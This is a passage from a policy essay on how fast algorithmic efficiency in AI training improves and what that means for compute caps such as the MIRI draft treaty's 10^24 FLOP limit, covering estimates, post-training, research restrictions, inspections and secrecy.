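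Better data may have contributed more than either. In 2019 a typical public collection of training text, OpenWebText, held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers could use UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and keeps the pages that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with different combinations of each year's public data and public model design. Between 2019 and 2025, newer data raised efficiency 12-fold and newer designs raised it 3.7-fold.

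A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the compute. This roughly thirtyfold saving was possible only because BERT had already been trained, and training both models took 103 per cent of BERT's compute.

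### Estimating the rate from released models

The cleanest test would be to train an old design on a modern budget and compare it with a new one. That costs too much at the scale of leading models, so most researchers estimate algorithmic progress from models already released. For each model they need a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute, which companies often keep secret.

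Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly gain in the MIRI draft. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They attributed part of the improvement to bigger models and more text, and the rest to the passage of time. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, which most writers round to threefold.

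The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of roughly two to six, but this looks too narrow. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with updated data gave an interval of 1.5 to 64. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower, and Ho himself calls the criticism potentially devastating. The study's data also stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so its result is best read as a historical estimate.

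Ho and a different group of co-authors tried another method a year later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began with the problem that a benchmark (a standard test) is useful for only a year or two before the best models score nearly full marks. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation to all of them:

**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

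Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Since many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no test in common. A second equation then relates capability to compute:

**capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b**

The number k measures how much capability rises when developers add compute without changing their methods, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so a year of better methods raised capability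 by about the same amount as multiplying compute by six.

The result depends heavily on those 12 Llama models. Two of the families imply rates of fourfold and fivefold, but the third, Llama 3.1, implies twentyfold. Its k is lower, meaning extra compute added less capability, so better methods have to explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues suspect something is wrong with the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to discard it. With statistical error included, their range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

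On their scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 points a year. If these rough estimates are right, freezing the compute of every training run would have removed a little less than half of the yearly progress.

### The cost of matching an older model

These rates describe progress among the most capable models. The compute needed to copy an existing capability may fall much faster, because the developer can learn from stronger models and already knows that the goal is possible. A violator with a small hidden cluster would probably be copying existing capabilities.

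Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, measured this catch-up rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used Epoch AI's compute estimates and the testing company Artificial Analysis's capability index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He fitted a line through those models to measure how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

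One of his checks compares two capable models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about fortyfold in a year.

However, single models can badly distort the method's results. At one capability level, the first model recorded was xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. The rates for individual levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. When a critic objected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model were producing the result, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

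The same critic pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes the gains look larger than they are. But the critic still predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. Scher's best guess, after considering other evidence, was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. The exact rate is very uncertain, but threefold a year now looks too low an estimate for the fall in compute needed to match an existing capability.

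Newer work shows the same split between leaders and followers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. Training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over that period, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year.

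Followers made much larger efficiency gains. The compute needed to reach a fixed, low score on a broad test of knowledge fell by a factor of 50 among the main developers, and by almost 8,000 when smaller developers are included, although a figure that large probably owes something to distillation and to training aimed at the test. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between developers at any one time, with the most efficient company getting about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. An inspector who sees only a cluster's size would therefore struggle to judge how good a model it could produce.

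### Do small training runs gain as much as large ones?

Every rate so far is based on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by undoing improvements one at a time in a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give almost 22-fold.

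They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction and all the smaller improvements brought the total reduction since 2012 to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of that total. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over roughly a decade might have been only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

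Epoch AI notes that these experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about large models extrapolate the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out everything invented after 2023 and rely on other researchers' estimates for the effect of better data.

Patel and Han do cover data and go up to 2025, but their training runs were also small, at most 10^19 FLOP. Newer data and designs together gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate in the 2024 study. Part of that gap may be progress that appears only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues would predict. For data, however, Patel and Han suspect that improvements help small models more, because a small model has little room for poor text while a large one can absorb almost anything.

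If algorithmic savings depend on scale, that would not make a cap of 10^24 FLOP much safer. A run of that size is about 75 times larger than the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues find the big savings, so a developer at the cap already gets them. Scale dependence would help against violators with very small clusters, and against future methods that work well only in runs far above the cap. Even that protection may be temporary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found methods suited to large runs because budgets were growing, and that they might find better methods for small runs if budgets stopped growing.

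The table compares the main estimates. The rate for Mertens and colleagues comes from converting their 7.5-fold gain, and Scher's range is his own judgement.

| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
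| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022 to 2025 | about 3.5× | none given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | none given |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

The narrow range in the last row reflects only the noise within one set of experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that similar numbers can also mislead. One well-known figure, about threefold a year, is the rate at which better algorithms have lowered the price of running a model, not the cost of training it.

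Ho's personal guess in the Epoch AI post is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year across all training, including the later stages, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He says he might give a different number on another day. A planner who assumed threefold would be near the low end of that interval.

### Five years under a fixed cap

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, and methods keep improving at a steady rate. After five years, a run at the cap would match a run today that used 10^24 FLOP multiplied by the fifth power of the yearly gain. The last column shows how the smallest useful cluster shrinks, measured against one H100 at half utilisation.

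| Yearly gain | Today's compute that 10^24 FLOP would match after five years | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches today's 10^27 | Time for one H100 to do the work of today's 10^24 FLOP after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.3 | 48 days |
| 6× | 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.9 | 36 hours |
| 16× | 10^30 FLOP | 2.5 | 16 minutes |

If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, the strictest proposed ban, set at 10^24 FLOP, would after five years permit the equivalent of about a quarter of the compute the loosest ones permit now. At sixfold a year, it would permit nearly eight times what the loosest ones permit now. Even at twofold a year, the bottom of Ho's interval, 10^24 FLOP would after five years be equivalent to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP today.

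DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the compute that the MIRI draft would allow. At a rate of threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold in about 15 months, so by the spring of 2026 a developer could probably have trained a model as good as R1 within that limit.

The calculation is much less reliable for later years, because progress may not be steady. The 16-fold rate is especially doubtful over five years. It measures how quickly developers match what someone has already achieved, and nobody has trained a model with 10^30 FLOP. Once a run at the cap could equal the best existing model, there would be no stronger one to learn from, and progress should slow towards the rate at the frontier. The times for a single H100 are also too short if Gundlach and colleagues are right that small runs gain less. A large model may not fit in one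 chip's memory either.

Data could also run short. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed stock. Text written by AI models may make up the shortfall, but they did not test how well it works. Limits on compute might also slow the search for better methods, since Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

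Progress could also speed up. It has come partly in jumps, and another invention as important as the transformer could use up several years of a cap's safety margin at once. Scher and colleagues consider such jumps especially dangerous because they might come with little warning. With a steady threefold gain, officials could at least anticipate the problem and lower the limit each year. AI systems that do research could raise the rate of progress for much longer. Choosing better training text, for instance, largely means trying many options and measuring the results, which such systems might do well.

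Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that uninterrupted algorithmic progress would eventually make a single consumer graphics chip enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and that control through compute would then probably be infeasible. He considers this progress almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could, with difficulty, undo the spread of chips.

### Wider access and stronger leaders

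Better methods let more people afford a given capability, and they let those with the most compute build something better than anyone had before. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

If methods become ten times as efficient, a small developer with 10^24 FLOP can do what once took 10^25 FLOP, and a large one with 10^27 can do what once took 10^28. The small developer can now do many things it could not do before, but the large one still has a thousand times as much compute. The results of Mertens and colleagues fit this pattern, in which scale determines who leads and efficiency gains reduce the compute others need to reach the same capabilities later.

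In an open race, the large developer's lead gives everyone else some warning. If a new model were good at designing biological weapons, a developer with a thousandth of the compute would need 6.3 years to match it if the compute required fell threefold a year, or 2.5 years if it fell 16-fold a year. Governments could use that time to prepare vaccines, repair vulnerable software or restrict the most dangerous uses. This warning helps only if the large developer tests its model and reports what it finds, and if nobody steals or releases the model in the meantime.

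Under a cap, lawful developers would all stop at the same amount of compute, so none would be far ahead of the others, though they would still benefit from the performance effect. But someone with 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit thirtyfold in a year. That violator would then lead and might reach a dangerous capability before any lawful laboratory had studied it or built a defence.

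The cap would also have made it easier for a violator to get started if lawful researchers had kept publishing better methods. Governments that cap compute therefore have a reason to care about research papers as well as chips.

### Post-training from open models

A limit on total training FLOP works best when developers build each model from scratch. Many now start from a finished model and improve it through post-training, for example by training it on good answers or rewarding it when it solves problems. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, the simplest kind of post-training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training.

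The gains from post-training can be large. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. Those models learned to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. Another estimate equates the gains from individual post-training techniques to using 5 to 30 times the training compute. Companies publish so little about post-training that nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it improves each year.

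Anyone can do some of this with an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its parameters for download. Barnett notes that the largest such models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. No government could confirm that every copy had been deleted. A violator who downloads a model trained above the cap benefits from more training compute than the cap allows without using any of their own.

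The MIRI draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training would stop the most ambitious work but still allow a lot of smaller runs. One per cent of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1 is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the limit. A violator could skip the approval the draft requires and finish a run of that size in about a month on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored.

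Better methods weaken this limit as they do the main one. If post-training improved threefold a year, then after five years 10^23 FLOP would achieve what 2.4 × 10^25 achieves today, which is six times the total compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. But the 1 per cent figure describes ordinary fine-tuning, and some developers of reasoning models now use much more. Scher notes that xAI used a lot of post-training compute for Grok 4. A violator repeating work on that scale would need a bigger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

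Distillation creates a similar gap. The draft counts the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so a small model's total would leave out the compute used to train the large model it learned from. Regulators could add that compute to the small model's total. Any model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 would then break the 10^24 ban, however little compute its own developer had used. But a great deal of text on the web now comes from AI systems, and a developer may not know which model wrote a page. A rule strict enough to count all such text could cover almost every developer, and loosening it would make it easy to evade.

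### More computation when the model runs

A finished model can also do better if its user gives it more time to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or to produce many answers and pick the best. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so it adds nothing to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing laws and rules with training-compute thresholds, including the European Union's, and found that none imposes an obligation based on the computation used when a model runs.

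Adding run-time compute to the total would not solve the problem. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters that made 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, would use about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is 1/500,000 of the MIRI draft's training limit, and one H100 at half utilisation could supply it in just over half an hour.

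Longer reasoning has diminishing returns, which limits what a violator can gain from it. Each equal step of improvement usually requires a model to multiply the number of tokens it writes, so the cost soon becomes serious. Scher nevertheless thinks running models mostly costs too little to matter for catastrophic risks, and cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic replied that today's cheap tasks are not the catastrophic ones, and that harder tasks could cost enough to matter.

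Barnett argues that a model that became dangerous only with a huge amount of run-time compute would need a large cluster, which an agreement like the MIRI draft would already monitor. But a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The draft lets people run existing models on the assumption that they are safe. If longer reasoning or post-training that takes little compute made one of them catastrophically dangerous, inspectors would have to check what even the smallest clusters were running, and Barnett thinks containing the model might be prohibitively difficult.

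## Lower thresholds and limits on research

Researchers need chips to test new training methods, so a cap on compute might slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make the cap less effective. If the cap doesn't slow progress enough, governments could lower it as methods improve, restrict the research itself, or try to stop the results from spreading.

### How much compute a new method takes

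*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studies 36 improvements to pre-training that developers used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models these were based on. The improvements include the transformer, the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget, and several ways of spreading one training run over many chips.

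For each improvement, Barnett worked out the total training compute of all the models in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the answer was still right. Some of the nine did need a lot of hardware for short tests, the largest of which used chips with the combined speed of nearly 500 H100s.

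Barnett then asked how many of these improvements researchers could have developed under a cap. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The table counts the improvements on his list that fit within various compute budgets.

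| Compute allowed per research paper | Improvements still possible, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 |

The MIRI draft's training ban at 10^24 FLOP would not have prevented any of the 36. The published experiments behind all of them add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could perform in three years at half utilisation. The draft's limit also applies to each training run separately, whereas the budgets in the table cover every experiment in a paper.

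These improvements took more compute to develop than the published figures show. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and other teams often use more compute later to confirm that a method works in large models. Barnett also had to leave out whatever companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

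The compute used to develop each algorithmic improvement rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine improvements that used the least. If this continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress. But the trend reflects how much compute researchers chose to use, and they may have needed much less.

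### Are large experiments the bottleneck?

AI companies evidently think large experiments are worth the money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. A company with 100,000 H100s could repeat all the published experiments on Barnett's list in about four hours. It would have little reason to use that many chips for research if small experiments could answer all its questions.

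Small experiments can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI's mistaken 2020 advice on how to divide a compute budget came partly from testing models that were too small. Barnett estimates that DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP on the experiments that corrected it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by putting in more thought. In their model, algorithms improve at this rate:

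**rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(research compute, labour)^λ**

A is the quality of the algorithms so far, and φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. F combines compute and labour into one measure of research effort. The exponent λ accounts for effort wasted when many people work in parallel, and θ is a constant. The most important parameter in F is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. More labour can make up for a lack of compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually limits research, however many researchers join.

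Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. When they assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which become more expensive every year, the estimate fell to −0.10. This is effectively zero and means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

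Whitfill and Wu can't tell from their data which version is right. They had to assume that every company always uses a third as much compute for research as for training. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests about nine times as much, although its definitions of the categories may differ.

If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest permitted run, as in the second version, a lower cap means each experiment needs less compute. A company with 100,000 H100s at half utilisation could run an experiment of 10^27 FLOP only once every four months, but one of 10^24 FLOP every three hours. Governments that capped the size of training runs might therefore speed up the search for methods that work well just below the cap, unless they also limited experiments.

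AI systems are beginning to supply some of the labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a multiple of about four for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Workers are poor judges of their own productivity, but the figures have been rising.

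The same paper estimates whether this help could make progress accelerate by itself, without more people or chips, by multiplying three numbers:

- Algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, a ratio of 1.
- Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to Epoch AI's index of model capability.
- Each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by roughly 9 per cent, or 0.09.

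The product is about 0.6, and acceleration would sustain itself only if it were above 1. Reaching 1 would take a productivity gain of about 15 per cent per point. The calculation is very rough, but the paper also finds that the gain per point has been increasing.

A limit on training does not stop a company from using its existing models as researchers. If experiments are the bottleneck, these models will run short of chips, as human researchers do. If labour can replace compute, as in the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms could improve faster under a cap than they do today. A cap seems likely to slow progress on methods that help only in very large runs, but no government should rely on one to protect itself from better algorithms.

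### Lowering the limit every year

If methods become three times as efficient each year, regulators can hold the permitted capability roughly steady by dividing every limit by three each year. The table applies this to the limits in the MIRI draft.

| Years after the start | Training ban | Approval required above | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
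| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.6 H100s |

If efficiency grows threefold a year, the cluster limit falls to a single H100 after two and a half years. If it grew sixfold a year, that would take about a year and a half. The fastest gaming cards have roughly a fifth of an H100's speed, so even at the threefold rate the limit would reach them after about four years.

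Scher and colleagues refuse to go that far because they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Barnett and colleagues give the idea their lowest rating for technical readiness. Inspectors already struggle to find a cluster of 100 chips, and they would have to track millions of people with good gaming computers.

Under a falling compute limit, lawful developers could keep building the same models only if they knew the latest methods, which need less compute. A university using methods from three years earlier could no longer train the models it used to.

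Governments would also have to agree on each cut to the threshold, and under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could veto it. An automatic schedule would avoid yearly disputes, but the drafters would have to guess the rate in advance. If they cut the threshold threefold a year and methods improved sixfold, the permitted capability, measured in today's compute, would double every year and reach 32 times the intended level after five years.

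Lowering the limit over time therefore gains a few years at most. To keep it above the computing power of ordinary computers for longer, governments would have to slow algorithmic progress, and Scher and colleagues see no way to do that without restricting research.

### Which research the MIRI draft would restrict

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary here. Their draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored sites, the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. They would also leave room to add entirely different approaches to AI, such as imitating the structure of the brain. Such an approach might need so little compute that limits on chips would not matter.

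A research division within the agreement's technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Member states would have to stop prohibited work within their borders, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, provided the work did not advance general abilities.

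The draft's list of approved techniques supports these rules. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, that method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

This check would catch the use of a new method more often than its discovery. Developers may train below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone, and 24 of the 36 improvements on Barnett's list took less than that in total. The list could keep new methods out of lawful medium-sized models, which would stop the permitted capability from gradually rising. But it would not stop a violator with hidden chips from using whatever researchers had found in small experiments.

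### How many people would have to be watched?

Satellites can't detect ideas, so the draft relies mainly on people. Each member state would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in related fields, explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, possibly with someone from the home government present, and track where those who had done restricted work were employed. They could also station auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Informants would receive legal protection and offers of asylum.

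Scher and colleagues base their estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of relevant people partly on published lists of contributors. They counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models, then estimated about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies after allowing for those that publish no lists. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, may be critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics.

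Two large governments could watch 5,000 people, but they would miss some important work. Academic researchers produced seven of the 36 improvements on Barnett's list, including FlashAttention (a faster way to do the transformer's central calculation) and AdamW (a common method for adjusting a model's parameters). Some of those researchers would have been on a list of 70,000 names but not on a list of company staff.

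Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking key researchers. They rate two other measures one step lower, as needing significant effort: a workable definition of forbidden research and surveillance of researchers' activities. They also suggest that developers include a ban on algorithmic research in the rules they give their AI models. This could reduce how much AI models help with such research, at least when companies run the models on their own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to ignore the ban.

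### Inspectors inside AI companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, propose starting with the companies that matter most. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI laboratories. They could read, but not change, staff messages, code, experiment records and logs of what the chips were doing. They could also question employees and walk through the data centres. Choussat and Khoja call this whole-lab inspection and stress that it needs no new technology, because companies already keep most of these records for their own use.

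Such access would reveal much more than a count of chips or FLOP. An inspector could see that a team was testing a new architecture in many small runs, each far below any threshold. Governments could also enforce finer rules, such as forbidding AI systems to start training runs by themselves, limiting how long they work without supervision, or allowing post-training for medicine but not for general coding ability. Inspectors would begin with the jobs that used the most compute and search the remaining records with AI tools.

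They would learn nothing about work outside the companies they visited. Staff could discuss an idea at home and test it on a small cluster elsewhere, and a determined government could move its best people to a secret project. Choussat and Khoja rely on records of chip production and sales, satellite images and electricity data to rule out large hidden projects. Those checks should work well enough for finding a secret rival to OpenAI, but much less well for finding a dozen researchers with a few machines.

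The proposal would also give each government the other's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja argue that states can steal most of them anyway, since employees often change jobs, companies share discoveries widely among their staff, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. They compare their proposal to the arms-control agreements under which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads. The comparison leaves out that reading a company's code can teach an expert how to train a better model, while counting warheads doesn't teach an inspector how to build one.

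### Disclosing how companies use their chips

A less intrusive option is to ask companies how they use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to improving AI, to safety research and to serving outside customers. Independent auditors would verify the reports. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, would also like companies to publish the figures.

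The auditors would check that the chips they could see were doing what the company claimed, and that the company had no other chips. A company might cheat by labelling capability research as safety work, or by using a model it sells to the public to do its research and counting this as serving customers. It could also rent another company's model to do the research. Auditors would therefore have to examine at least some of the work, as well as the compute totals.

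With reliable figures, governments could limit the compute a company uses for research, as well as the size of its training runs. Lifland thinks limiting research compute matters a great deal. If governments delay only the large runs, researchers keep finding better methods that go unused, and he calls this buildup a "software overhang". Capability could then jump as soon as the runs resumed, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime.

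Lifland gives the example of a rule that lets companies use only 10 per cent of their compute for AI research and development. This would severely restrict a company that wanted to test ideas in very large models, but a company with a million H100s would still have 100,000 for research, enough to repeat the published experiments on Barnett's list in an afternoon. How much such a rule slows progress therefore depends on the same unsettled question of whether large experiments are the bottleneck. The disclosures could help to answer it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that companies disclose much the same figures, because outsiders don't know how companies divide their research budgets.

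### Keeping methods secret

Governments could let research continue and try to stop the results from spreading. At present many results spread freely. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 improvements that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. Other organisations, many of them American companies, had published the remaining 12.

Keeping research secret could set violators back by several years. Mertens and colleagues found a 60-fold gap in efficiency between the best company and small developers, which equals 3.7 years of progress if efficiency triples each year. That is an upper limit on the delay, because part of the gap must come from skill, better data and other things that a thief couldn't easily copy. A violator limited to published methods would need more chips for the same result, so inspectors would be more likely to notice.

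Secrecy would not slow discovery in the companies that kept the secrets, so models trained lawfully at the cap would still become more capable every year. Methods already public would remain public. Other researchers can find a secret method independently, especially once they know that someone has made it work.

Protecting secrets from a major intelligence service would be very hard, for the reasons Choussat and Khoja give. Barnett and colleagues think that protecting algorithmic secrets needs significant effort but no scientific breakthrough. Criminals and small states are easier to keep out. Keeping them out may be enough under a joint cap, because the United States and China would have less to fear from each other's knowledge than from a method that anyone with 100 chips could use. Inspectors from the two governments could then read a company's code while both governments kept it secret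 from everyone else, although each additional inspector would increase the risk of a leak.

### Objections to research limits

Many scientists would object to any such limits on principle. The MIRI draft would make it illegal to teach or publish some results in mathematics and computer science, and officials would question innocent people about their work. The ban would also have drawbacks for everyone else, since more efficient training saves electricity and lets hospitals and universities build models they could not otherwise afford. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, but someone who considers that risk remote has no reason to do so.

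American courts might not allow limits on AI research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

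A ban would also be hard to define. The draft permits research on particular applications, but the paper that introduced the transformer presented it mainly as a translation system. Almost every language model now splits text into tokens using some version of byte-pair encoding, which also came from research on translation. DeepSeek-V3 uses a technique for speeding up graphics chips from 2014, three years before the transformer. A careful official could have approved all three. Scher and colleagues would let their research division revise the boundaries as it learned more, but the results might already be published by then.

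Researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement. Such a country would have trouble importing 100,000 chips, but it could easily offer a good salary, a small cluster and the freedom to publish. If researchers there published even one important method, violators everywhere could use it. The draft makes members responsible for work they fund or assist across borders, but it doesn't bind a country that never joined. Paying researchers might do more to keep them at home. In 1994 the United States and other governments set up a centre to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work, so that they would not sell their skills abroad.

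History offers some support to both sides. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Since then, control over uranium and plutonium has probably done more than secrecy to limit the number of nuclear states. Cryptography requires no scarce material, and strong encryption spread around the world even though the American government restricted its export as a military technology until 1996 and placed secrecy orders on hundreds of patents. Training methods are more like cryptography than bombs, except that using them still requires chips.

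Biologists have a better record of restraint. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they agreed on guidelines for combining the genes of different organisms and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. But they were protecting themselves and their neighbours from an accident, and most could continue their careers under the guidelines. AI researchers would have to give up work that is central to their field and often pays extremely well.

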